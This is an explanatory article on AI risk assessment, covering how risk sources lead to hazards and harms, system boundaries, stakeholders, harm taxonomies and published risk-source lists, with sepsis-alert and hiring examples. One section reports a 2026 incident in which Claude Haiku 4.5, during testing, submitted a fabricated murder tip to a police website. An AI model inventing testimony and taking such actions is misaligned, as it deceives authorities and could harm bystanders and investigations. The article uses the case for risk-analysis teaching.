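# How AI risk sources lead to system-level harms, and how to assess them

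## What risk sources, hazards and harms are

AI risk assessment means identifying how an AI system could injure people, damage equipment or deprive someone of a service they are due, and judging how likely and how serious that would be. Engineers first developed most of its vocabulary for machinery, cars and medical devices, where the fault is often in an identifiable part. The vocabulary fits trained models slightly less well.

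Four terms describe how an AI system can lead to harm. A risk source is a feature of the system, its data, its development or its use that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. Examples include a model update and training data with very few older patients. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as "sick patients go unflagged". The whole system includes the AI system (the model plus the software, interfaces and hardware through which it acts) and the people, equipment and procedures around it. A hazardous situation arises when circumstances expose people, property or the environment to a hazard. Harm is what follows if nothing intervenes. It can be injury, death, damage to property or the environment, or interference with a person's rights, including unfair denial of a service.

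The terms "hazard" and "harm" are adapted from *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, in which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC advise drafters of other standards on how to write about safety. Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and limits harm to health, property and the environment. The addition of rights comes from the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that requires providers of high-risk AI systems to address risks to fundamental rights as well. "Risk source" comes from ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, which gives organisations of any kind general guidelines on managing risk.

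### A pedestrian and a job-seeker

Self-driving cars use neural networks to spot pedestrians. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that standard detection models recognise light-skinned pedestrians markedly better than dark-skinned ones. The risk source may be biased training data or the model's design, for instance its loss function (the formula minimised in training) or the metrics the developers chose for judging performance. The hazard is a car that does not reliably slow down for some pedestrians. The hazardous situation begins when one of those pedestrians steps into the road ahead of the car, and the harm is the collision.

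The same paper mentions a CV screening tool that ought not to discriminate by gender. Suppose an employment agency uses such a tool to choose which job-seekers to put forward to employers. The risk source is a model trained on past hires, most of whom were men. The hazard is a ranking that places women below equally qualified men. A hazardous situation arises when a particular woman applies and the agency considers only the candidates at the top of the list. The harm is that she loses a placement she had a fair claim to, probably without ever finding out, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

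A missed pedestrian is an error in a single instance, so a camera recording would reveal it. A single rejected CV wouldn't reveal a biased screening system, because it looks like any other rejected CV. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, a classifier may need, depending on its purpose, to be both right in each case and about equally accurate for different groups, and a failure of the second requirement appears only across many applicants.

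### Why a model error is not yet a harm

In both stories, several things had to happen between the model's error and the harm. The harm might have been avoided if the car had been crawling through a car park, or if a recruiter had read the whole pile. Medical device makers have distinguished faults from harm for years. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023) reprints ISO's advice on applying ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. According to that advice, the probability of a fault is not the probability of harm, since a fault can start a sequence of events that never reaches a hazardous situation, and a hazardous situation does not always end in harm.

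A power-grid case from Schnitzer and colleagues has the same structure. A neural network analyzes voltage and current to detect a type of ground fault that can start wildfires and that specialists find hard to identify. When it detects one, it alerts a human operator, who decides what to do. A missed fault is dangerous, but it causes a fire only if it ignites something. After a false alarm, the operator can check the data before shutting anything down. The network's error rate alone is therefore not an estimate of fires or blackouts, and two operators using identical software could face quite different risks.

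Harm can also occur without an error. ISO's guidance gives the example of a defibrillator, which delivers an electric shock as part of its normal operation. Carmakers met a version of this problem when they began to use AI. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, ties hazards to malfunctions, but a pedestrian detector can fail to detect someone even when no component malfunctions. A later companion document on the "safety of the intended functionality", ISO/PAS 21448, covers situations in which the design itself falls short. An assessor who looks only for malfunctions will overlook a model that meets its specification when the specification allows it to miss one case in five.

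Faults can be random or systematic. Random faults come from wear, corrosion or contamination, and engineers can often estimate their probability. Systematic faults come from mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance, and their probability is hard to estimate. They lie dormant until a particular combination of inputs occurs, and that combination then produces the failure every time. One example in the guidance is a hepatitis test whose antibody does not detect some variants of the virus. A model that fails to recognize a condition in one type of patient looks much more like this systematic fault than a random one.

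### Other meanings of the same words

Other papers use these terms differently. Schnitzer and colleagues' 2023 framework uses "AI hazards" for root causes, the underlying reasons why a system cannot keep up its intended function. Its list of 24 includes discriminative data bias, data drift and lack of explainability, which are all risk sources in the sense given above. The lead author's usage has since shifted. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) derives 40 "AI-specific risk sources" from the text of the AI Act, including "harmful data bias".

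*Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, by Arcangelo Leone de Castris, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, uses "hazard" for something further down the chain from risk source to harm. The hazards it lists for each risk source are mostly bad outputs and failures, such as inaccurate results or leaked information, but they also include damage to health and safety, which is harm by Guide 51's definition. Writers can therefore use "hazard" to mean a cause, an output or an injury, so it is worth checking which is meant before comparing two lists.

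"System level" is a more misleading term. For tracing harm, it means the AI system together with the people, equipment and procedures around it. But Schnitzer and colleagues (2023) use "AI system" for the software alone, and "AI application" for the larger whole that includes the hardware and operating environment. They place data drift at the system level, where it is mainly the developer's responsibility, and poor transparency to users at the application level, where domain experts are needed as well. A reader who applied their usage here would look for system-level harm in the software, although people are harmed outside it.

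### Two definitions of risk

"Risk" itself has two definitions in current standards, and the choice between them affects what an assessor goes looking for.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be positive, negative or both. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risk and is meant to be used alongside ISO 31000. Its clauses mirror those of ISO 31000, and it uses the same definition of risk. ISO 31000 is under revision, and the new version, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), was at committee-draft stage in January.

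Safety engineers define risk more narrowly, as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, ISO 14971 and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) all use this definition. The last of these is the draft European standard prEN 18228, which the European standards bodies are writing to support the AI Act. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The draft could still change, because the German consultation on it, announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), closed only on 11 November 2026.

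The two definitions differ in whose losses count. The objectives definition covers the organisation's own losses and gains, while the harm definition covers losses to anyone the product might hurt. Both approaches can describe risk in terms of likelihood and consequences. ISO 31000, which uses the objectives definition, also calls for risk to be expressed through events, consequences and likelihood. Leone de Castris counts the AI framework of NIST, the American standards institute, among the organisational approaches even though it defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences.

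In the employment agency example, an assessor who starts from the agency's objectives considers what could affect them, such as a discrimination lawsuit, bad press, a supplier's bankruptcy, or the tool filling vacancies faster than planned. Leone de Castris groups the internal costs as financial, reputational and legal. An assessor who starts from harm asks who could lose a placement unfairly, how often, and how much it would matter to them. If rejected women never learn why they were rejected, a lawsuit is unlikely and the risk to the agency looks small, but the harm to the women is just as large.

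A careful organisation could close that gap. Under ISO 31000, it can choose "no applicant loses out because of her sex" as an objective, but it doesn't have to, and organisations tend to set revenue objectives without prompting. The harm definition also has gaps. It is easy to leave a supplier's bankruptcy off a list of harms until the supplier's software stops working on a hospital ward. The risk figure also excludes a system's benefits, so someone has to weigh them separately.

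The harm definition is better for examining how AI comes to injure people or treat them unfairly. Similarly, the final draft of ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a specification on machine-learning devices, describes the objectives definition as useful for organisational and business risk, and applies the harm definition to patients. The finished specification, published in June 2026, does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. From here on, "risk" means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, unless stated otherwise.

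### Splitting the probability in two

Medical device practice often divides the probability of harm, P, into two factors. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm:

P = P1 × P2

The guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints applies this to a wire carrying 220 volts under the cover of a medical device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off the wire (0.1), the user connects the device and turns it on (0.1), and then the user removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying these gives P1, the probability that someone is exposed to the live wire, which is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. P2 is the probability that this exposure causes a given harm, and its illustrative values are 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives a one-in-a-million chance of discomfort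 and a one-in-100-million chance of death. An assessor has to assess each harm separately, because the worst outcome may not be the largest risk.

The example can simply multiply the probabilities of the four events because it treats them as independent. When one event makes the next more likely, each factor must be the probability of that event given the events before it.

Where P1 ends and P2 begins is partly a matter of choice. In *Risk Basics For Medical Devices*, Joseph Tartal, who works in industry education at the US Food and Drug Administration, illustrates the split with a car in heavy traffic. He treats the hazardous situation as the moment when a distracted driver hits the car in front, and the harm as a large dent. The hazardous situation could just as well begin earlier, when the driver is distracted and the gap is too short. ISO's guidance does not require the split, which can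 be useful mainly because data on P1 and P2 tend to come from different places.

### The example alert

A hypothetical case shows how risk sources, hazards and harms are related. A hospital uses an AI system, which we call the example alert, to read patient records and warn staff when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the numbers in this example are invented.

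The hospital admits 20,000 patients a year, and 1,000 of them have sepsis. The alert detects 80% of real cases (its sensitivity), so it misses 200. Staff catch 70% of those 200 in time by their own observation. That leaves 60 patients whose treatment starts late, and 10% of them suffer serious harm.

| Link in the chain | In the example alert | Patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | For instance, training data with few older patients | – |
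| Hazard | Patients with sepsis go unflagged | 200 |
| Hazardous situation | Staff miss the case too, and treatment starts late | 60 |
| Harm | Serious harm from the delay | 6 |

Per admission, the chance of a hazardous situation is the chance of having sepsis, times the chance that the alert misses it, times the chance that staff then miss it as well:

P1 = 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003

P2 is 0.1, so P1 × P2 is 0.0003, or three in 10,000 admissions. Over 20,000 admissions, that is the six patients in the table.

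The 0.30 is questionable. It has to be the rate at which staff overlook patients *whom the alert has already missed*, and those may well be the patients with the least obvious symptoms. If a hospital measured how often its staff overlook sepsis across all sepsis patients and used that rate in the formula, the result could easily be too low.

The boundary between P1 and P2 could also be drawn differently. If the hazardous situation starts as soon as the alert misses someone, P1 becomes 0.01 and P2 becomes 0.03. The product is still 0.0003, but the staff's vigilance now counts towards P2 instead of P1, so two assessors who quote different values of P2 may not actually disagree. The values also depend on the denominator. P1 is 0.003 per admission but 0.06 per patient with sepsis, and although the second figure is twenty times larger, both describe the same 60 people.

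Six a year also doesn't measure the effect of installing the alert. To work that out, the hospital would need to know how many patients came to serious harm before it had the alert, and to count any harm false alarms do to people who never had sepsis.

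## Setting the system boundary and listing who can be harmed

The count of six harmed patients a year in the example alert depends on treating the ward, as well as the software, as part of the system. So before looking for things that could go wrong, an assessor needs to write down what the system is for, how people might misuse it and the conditions it will run in. They then need to decide what counts as part of the system and who it could harm.

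### Purpose, misuse and operating conditions

Under the draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC, the provider begins risk identification with the intended purpose and then considers reasonably foreseeable misuse, before looking for hazards. The draft takes the terms "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from the AI Act. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its specific context and conditions, and both the instructions and the provider's sales materials count towards it. If a brochure for the example alert showed a nurse using it on a children's ward, the provider would struggle to argue later that the intended purpose excluded children.

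Misuse covers any use outside the intended purpose, with or without bad intent, that could result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a ward manager who is short of beds might send home the patients with the lowest sepsis scores. The provider built the alert to flag patients for staff to check, and a low score is poor evidence that someone is well enough to leave. Another program might also use the scores to reorder the doctors' rounds without the provider's knowledge.

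The operating conditions for the example alert might be that the patients are adults on general wards, that staff record vital signs at least every four hours, and that someone on duty always carries the pager. These conditions are easy to check, but any of them could fail on a difficult night.

### Operational design domains

Engineers who work on automated driving call a written description of the conditions in which a system should work properly an operational design domain, or ODD. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its ODD might include only highway driving in clear weather.

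*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed operational design domains (ODDs) for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that most audits examine a model's general properties without specifying where it will be used, and that a model that can do almost anything has too many possible uses for its risk to be assessed this way. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements, rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf similarly wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model.

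Roads and weather don't carry over to a chatbot, so Khlaaf's ODD has five other categories:

- the application area, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including those the model makes judgements about
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or a sensor
- protected characteristics, such as age or race
- assets, such as money, data and equipment

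The assessor picks an application and works through combinations of the other categories. One sample entry, which combines health, training data and race, describes a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancers on non-white skin. Another describes workers who label hateful material for training and may suffer lasting distress before anyone has used the product.

This stretches the original idea quite a lot. "Race" and "money" are good prompts for finding hazards, but they are not operating conditions. Nobody can use them to decide when to switch the system off, and that decision is a main reason for giving a car an ODD.

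General-purpose models are a harder problem. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) point out in *AI-Related Risk* that people use these models in ways their designers never anticipated, so nobody can list all the hazards in advance. A provider can still restrict the contexts of use, or start with a small group of users and monitor what happens. They acknowledge that some risks may emerge only at large scale, so a small trial would miss them.

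### Where to draw the boundary

Suppose the assessor of the example alert draws the boundary around the model, which takes in patient records, issues warnings and detects 80% of sepsis cases. Now suppose the paging software loses 5% of the correct warnings, which affects 40 of the 800 patients whose sepsis the model detected. If staff catch 70% of those 40 on their own, as they do with the cases the model misses, another 12 patients get treatment late and about one more a year suffers serious harm. The model's sensitivity is still 80%, because the warnings were lost after the model issued them.

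Staff behaviour can matter more. If nurses come to rely on the alert and catch 50% of the cases it misses instead of 70%, the number of late treatments among those 200 patients rises from 60 to 100, and the number of cases of serious harm from six to ten. No test of the model would reveal this either. The model's developers count a false alarm as an error, but on the ward it may also take a nurse away from a patient who needs her.

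The boundary should therefore include whatever can turn an error into harm or prevent that from happening. For the example alert, that means the records system, the pagers, the staff and their routines. The boundary can't include everything, so the laboratory that tests the blood samples could reasonably stay outside, provided the assessor writes down the assumption that results come back within, say, two hours, and names someone to check it. The provider and the deployer, here the hospital, also depend on assumptions that only the other can verify, because the provider doesn't control night staffing and the hospital can't inspect the training data.

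If the system boundary includes a "human in the loop", it also needs to specify that person's role. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles, borrowed from legal scholarship, including correcting errors, carrying accountability and simply being a "warm body". The 70% catch rate is based on the assumption that a nurse is there to correct errors and has time to look at patients the alert has not flagged.

### Who can lose what

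A statement of purpose usually describes what the system should do for its user and leaves out everyone else. In Khlaaf's driving example, the system requirement is that the car should get into the right lane for a turn. Only the matching safety requirement covers other road users. Under that requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit.

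A stakeholder list puts those people in from the start. For the example alert it might look like this:

- Patients with sepsis can lose their health or their lives through a missed or late warning.
- Patients without sepsis can receive drugs they don't need, or wait while staff deal with a false alarm.
- Nurses and doctors can lose time, and can take the blame for a warning they ignored or one they trusted.
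- People whose records trained the model can lose privacy, even if they have never set foot in this hospital.
- The hospital and the provider can lose money, reputation and lawsuits.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method, has a similar starting point, since it begins with "losses", meaning whatever stakeholders consider unacceptable to lose.

Software teams are used to starting with risks to their own project or organisation. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) reviewed two established lists of software risks. Only one of the twelve risks in the first list, and two of the 64 in the second, concerned users, society or the environment. Nearly all the rest were threats to the project or to the organisation running it. A team that adapts such a list for an AI system will probably cover the risks to itself thoroughly but overlook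 many of the harms to others.

### A false tip to the police

Some stakeholders have no connection with the system. In July 2026 Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and it submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Stan (2026) adds in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the model left no name or contact details.

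The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

The model's instructions, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A list of the people a submitted form could affect might have prompted another rule, because a false murder tip can waste a detective's week, give a family false hope or direct suspicion at a passer-by. The operating conditions, "randomly selected webpages", were also barely defined.

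Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of the outcome. The only known effect in Philadelphia was the work of tracing the tip, so the case was closer to a near miss than to a serious harm. But the safeguard that worked belonged to the police site, not to Anthropic. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent 81 days on it before anyone told them it was false, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, which considerably narrows the operating conditions.

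### Kinds of harm

After listing the people who could be harmed, the assessor asks what kinds of harm each could suffer. Death and injury are the obvious ones. Equipment damage can disrupt a service, as when a transformer burns out and a town loses power. A service can also stop without equipment damage, for instance if a grid operator cuts the power because of a false alarm. Either kind of disruption can lead to injury.

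Unfair allocation means that someone loses a share of what the system helps to distribute, like the job-seeker who misses a placement because of her sex. Poorer service means that everyone can use the system but it works less well for some. Tan and colleagues describe public services that replace human staff with chatbots trained on the prestige form of a language, when the people most in need of welfare may speak only a colloquial form. If those people give up and never receive the money, poorer service has led to unfair allocation. Harm to the organisation also belongs on the list, preferably under its own heading so that it doesn't draw attention away from the other harms.

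Published frameworks group harms differently. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) groups them by who or what is harmed: people (individuals, groups and societies), organisations, and ecosystems, which include the natural environment, supply chains and the financial system. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews computing research and identifies five types of harm: representational (such as demeaning stereotypes), allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and social-system.

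The AI Act defines "serious incident" for a different purpose, which is to specify the events that providers of high-risk systems must report to the authorities. An incident qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

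| Harm | NIST | AI Act "serious incident" | Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late sepsis treatment causes serious injury | People | Yes | Nearest fit is interpersonal, which includes diminished health |
| A job-seeker loses a placement because of her sex | People | Yes, if it breaches a law protecting her rights | Allocative |
| An alert works less well for older patients, with no injury so far | People (group) | Only if it breaches such a law | Quality of service |
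| A control error wrecks a factory's machinery | Organisation | Yes, if the damage is serious | No clear place |
| Image search shows nurses only as women | People (group), loosely | Probably not | Representational |
| A hospital's reputation suffers | Organisation | No | No clear place |

NIST's grouping seems the most useful for a first pass because it follows the stakeholder list. It covers unfairness in little detail. Shelby and colleagues make finer distinctions there, but their types are of little use for classifying broken machines. The Act's definition is a poor guide to possible harms because it sets a threshold for events that have already happened. Read literally, its infrastructure clause might not cover a day-long blackout that engineers fully repaired.

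European documents also treat property damage differently. The draft standard considers damage to property or the environment when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The "serious incident" definition, which the same draft reproduces, includes serious property damage whether or not it affects anyone's health or rights. A provider that followed only the draft's scope could leave wrecked machinery out of the assessment and still have to report the damage.

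### Why the same error hurts some people more

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, all of which must be present for there to be any risk. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, exposure is the number of people and buildings in its path, and vulnerability depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. Zanotti and colleagues apply this division to AI.

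On this view, AI systems can be worrying for different reasons. A system that diagnoses skin cancer has a high hazard, because one mistake can kill. A recommender system on a social network does little damage to most individuals, but it reaches nearly every user. Social robots for older people or autistic children are mostly low in hazard and work in small, controlled settings, but they are a concern because their users are vulnerable.

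Even within one system, an average can hide differences in how vulnerable people are. In the example alert, 10% of the 60 patients who get treatment late, or six patients, suffer serious harm. If 20 of the 60 are frail, and the delay seriously harms 20% of them but only 5% of the other 40, then the six are four frail patients and two others. The frail patients are a third of the group but suffer two-thirds of the serious harm, although the model made the same error in every case.

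Frailty can make an error worse, but so can features of the situation. Tan and colleagues list several that are unrelated to health. An inaccurate essay-scoring program matters little for homework feedback, more for school grades, and a great deal for a national exam that decides who gets into university. It also matters whether people can opt out. If one agency wrongly rejects a job-seeker, they can try another, unless the town has only one or all the agencies use the same tool.

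A list of "vulnerable groups" is only a start. Zanotti and colleagues ask whether the traditional groups, such as children and older people, are still adequate for AI. For example, a healthy 30-year-old on an understaffed ward at night may be more vulnerable to a missed alert than a frail patient whose daughter is sitting by the bed.

The division also helps identify remedies that don't require changing the model. The hospital could reduce exposure by running the alert only on wards with enough nurses to back it up. It could reduce vulnerability by having someone check frail patients every few hours, whatever the alert shows.

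### Ranking unlike harms

An assessor with limited time has to rank harms by severity to decide which to deal with first. Khlaaf offers a single four-level scale, based partly on a US military safety standard. The top level, "catastrophic", includes death, permanent total disability and significant loss of assets. "Critical" includes discrimination that may result in mental or physical harm, and consequential errors that affect many people. "Major" covers injury or consequential error affecting a few people, and "minor" covers harm with no long-term effect.

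A scale like this is quick to use, but some of its equivalences are hard to defend. It puts a death on the same level as a large financial loss. It also includes the number of victims in severity, so the job-seeker's lost placement is "major" if it happens to a few women and "critical" if it happens to many. The assessor may then count the same victims again when estimating how often the harm occurs.

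A deeper objection is that rights and injuries don't belong on one scale at all. Nobody can say how many unfair job rejections equal a broken hip, and any figure would be a value judgement, probably made by someone who will suffer neither. Rights also work partly as limits on how people may be treated. Many people think it wrong to discriminate against an applicant even if she finds a better job the next day, yet a scale that measured only her loss would record almost nothing. The draft European standard partly reflects this view in a separate annex on fundamental rights, which includes how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them.

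However, refusing to rank harms doesn't avoid the judgement. A hospital that spends its whole safety budget on missed sepsis and none on unequal service has ranked missed sepsis higher, even if it never wrote that down. One compromise is to give each kind of harm its own column and line up the rows by how long the loss lasts and whether anyone can undo it. The scale below is an invented example.

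| Level | Health | Equipment and service | Fair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Death or permanent disability | Permanent loss of an essential service | Lasting loss of something basic, such as liberty or a home |
| 3 | Serious injury, with months of recovery | Essential service down for days, or costly equipment destroyed | Loss of a job, benefit or treatment, with no realistic way to get it back |
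| 2 | Injury that needs treatment but heals fully | Service down for hours, or repairable damage | Wrongful refusal that an appeal corrects within weeks |
| 1 | Brief discomfort | Short interruption | Extra effort or delay, but the same result in the end |

The job-seeker's loss is at level 3 on this scale rather than level 2, because she never learns why the agency passed her over and so can't appeal. Two harms at the same level deserve similar attention, but they don't necessarily involve the same amount of suffering. The levels only rank harms, so adding or averaging them across columns would be meaningless. The scale also doesn't resolve the objection about rights as limits, since no row covers a wrong that leaves its victim no worse off. An assessor can record such cases separately and ask whether the law permits them at all before asking how bad they are.

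## Finding risk sources and tracing them to harms

The assessor of the example alert now has a system boundary and a list of the people the system could harm. The next step is to find the features of the system that could cause harm and work out how. Published lists of risk sources help the assessor find these features, but an entry such as "lack of robustness" doesn't explain how anyone gets hurt, so the assessor also needs a way to trace each source to a harm.

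### Short lists

ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, has an annex on risk sources. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary from the body that coordinates standards in the United States, gives its seven groups:

- complexity of the environment
- lack of transparency and explainability
- level of automation
- machine learning
- system hardware
- system life cycle
- technology readiness, meaning how mature the technology is

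Using these groups is optional. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the identical European edition, labels the annex "informative". Peter Deussen, one of the standard's editors, stressed in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (2022) that the whole document is guidance, with no requirements and no basis for certification. The groups are also so broad that a hospital could discuss all seven and still not notice that its training data contains few older patients.

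*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) approaches the problem from workplace safety and lists eight sources of risk in two groups. Three are ethical: fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other five affect reliability and robustness: the complexity of the task and its environment, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and technological maturity.

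Five of the eight risk sources in Steimers and Schneider's list closely match ISO/IEC groups. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent lists would be, because Steimers and Schneider compared their draft with work under way in the ISO/IEC committee responsible for the standard. The lists differ on fairness, privacy and security, which ISO/IEC 23894 treats as objectives rather than risk sources. The standard's approach seems clearer. When a CV screening tool ranks women too low because of data on past hires, the data is the risk source and the unfair treatment of the job-seeker is the result.

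Steimers and Schneider also tested their list against fatal accidents from recent years, checking whether an assessor who worked through it would have had to deal with the technical faults that investigators later found. The list did well, but it had left out weak hardware, which was involved in some of the accidents, so they added an entry for it. The entry covers the machines that train a model as well as those that run it, since a memory fault during training can affect the finished model. This is a better test than most lists get, but the accident reports Steimers and Schneider cite concern automated vehicles, so the test is weak evidence of how well the list would work in a hospital or an employment agency.

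Their examples are often more useful than their headings. Someone might take a system that finds people in social network photos and use it to protect workers around a machine. It could fail to recognise workers in protective equipment because its training data contained nobody dressed like that. In another example, a robot arm must never grab a person. Recognising every possible person is hard, so the designers could remove much of the complexity, without improving the model, by allowing the arm to grip only certain workpieces that they can specify completely.

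### The 24 entries of the AI Hazard Management framework

In their 2023 framework, Schnitzer and colleagues list 24 "AI hazards", most of which are risk sources in the sense used here. They label each one with the stages of development or use at which it matters, the level at which someone has to act, and its "mode", which determines how to assess it.

Eleven entries are technical. One is overfitting, in which a model adapts so closely to its training data that it performs badly on new data. Developers can measure this by comparing the model's performance on training data and new data. Ten are procedural, meaning they come from people's decisions, such as choosing an untrustworthy data source. The quality of a decision usually can't be measured numerically, so the developer records the reasons for it and a second person checks them. The other three (discriminative data bias, harm to privacy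 and lack of explainability) are socio-technical. Measurements can help assess these, but people first have to decide what counts as discrimination or as an adequate explanation.

The labels make this list more practical than the first two, because each entry comes with a hint about what to do next. Despite its length, the list deals mainly with deep neural networks, because Schnitzer and colleagues built this first version around the needs of one industrial project.

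### Forty sources from the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems but doesn't list the risk sources behind them. Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) tried to recover those sources from the legal text. They divided Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate requirements, using words such as "shall" and "may" as markers. They then removed 24 that imposed no obligation of their own on providers or deployers, such as permissions and statements about the European Commission's powers, which left 87.

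Four raters judged that 27 of the 87 directly address an AI-specific risk source, 40 prescribe a process and 20 call for documents.

| Article of the AI Act | Requirements | Address an AI-specific source |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 |
| 13, transparency to deployers | 16 | 2 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 |
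| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 |

Article 9, on risk management, contributes no risk sources. It requires providers to identify all known and foreseeable risks, but leaves it to them to work out what those are. The sources in the other articles are therefore a minimum, and a provider who dealt only with those could still breach Article 9.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the AI-specific category, kappa was 0.61, which only just reaches the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement, and agreement between one pair of raters was only 0.46 on a similar measure. All four raters had backgrounds in AI engineering or research and worked at the same institution, so a group that included lawyers might well have sorted the requirements differently.

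The raters wrote a short label for each risk source they saw in the requirements. Two researchers merged the 107 labels into 40 sources, including 17 about data, 13 about the interaction between people and AI, and 10 technical ones. The labels came from 44 requirements, 17 of which the final vote had placed in another category, so the list is fairly inclusive.

Even so, Schnitzer and colleagues report that the Act's requirements don't explicitly address distribution shift, explainability or emergent behaviour (behaviour that the developers didn't plan). They make this point in discussing their results and leave a formal comparison with other lists to future work.

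The explainability gap is debatable, since one of the 40 entries is "AI output lacks interpretability". The gap on distribution shift looks more serious. The entry "Insufficiently representative data" covers a training set that was unsuitable from the start, but not one that was suitable in 2026 and may no longer match the hospital's patients in 2028.

### Comparing the lists

The table below gives the closest match in each list for four risk sources: data bias, model updates, sudden performance drops and opacity. Each source has its own section later.

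| Source | ISO/IEC 23894 | Steimers and Schneider | 24 AI hazards | 40 AI Act sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data bias | Machine learning | Fairness | Discriminative data bias; insufficient data representation | Harmful data bias; insufficiently representative data |
| Model updates | System life cycle | Continuous learning, under automation and control | No direct entry | No direct entry; nearest is self-reinforcing bias through feedback loops |
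| Sudden performance drops | Complexity of the environment | Data drift and concept drift, under complexity | Data drift; concept drift; operational data issues | No direct entry; nearest is lack of robustness |
| Opacity | Lack of transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Lack of explainability; poor transparency to end users | Lack of transparency during operation; output lacks interpretability |

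Model updates have the weakest coverage of any row. Steimers and Schneider discuss systems that keep learning during use, which can drift away from their specification, but none of the three more detailed lists has an entry for a new version that replaces an old one. The 2023 framework recommends retraining as a remedy for several other problems. An assessor who relied on that framework could approve a retrained model because retraining fixed the old problem, without checking what else had changed.

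For the example alert, the 24 entries are probably the best starting point because each comes with a suggested way to check it. The 40 AI Act sources cover the ward staff better, including automation bias (relying too much on a system's output), staff without the skills to oversee the system, and the lack of a way to stop it. Using both lists takes longer and produces some duplicates, but these are easy to delete.

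### The power grid detector

Schnitzer and colleagues tried their 2023 framework on a neural network for detecting dangerous ground faults from voltage and current data. They simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours over three sessions, and worked through four of the 24 entries.

They quickly ruled out discriminative data bias as irrelevant and recorded the reason, which was that the network uses only electrical measurements and no data about people. That is a sensible judgment about the data, but a detector can treat people unequally without having any data about them. If most of the training data came from city grids, the network might miss more faults on remote rural lines, and people living near them would face a greater risk of wildfire. Other entries in the framework could cover this problem, including insufficient data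 representation, but an assessor who read "bias: not relevant" might never connect them to fairness.

For robustness, they considered two kinds of disturbance, deliberate attacks and ordinary measurement noise. They thought an attack extremely unlikely, because creating false measurements and getting them into the system would take so much effort, but noise was a real concern. They planned to create a noisy version of the data, mostly by simulation, and to set a limit on how much worse the network could perform on it. If the network exceeded the limit, the developers would retrain it with noisy examples and test it again.

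Retraining can make a model less accurate overall, so the plan also included a check on general performance. For example, suppose the network detects 90% of faults in clean data and 80% in noisy data, and the gap between the two must not exceed five percentage points. After retraining, it detects 87% and 84%. The gap is now three points, so the network passes. But if four in five real faults occur when the signal is clean, its overall detection rate has fallen from 88% to about 86%.

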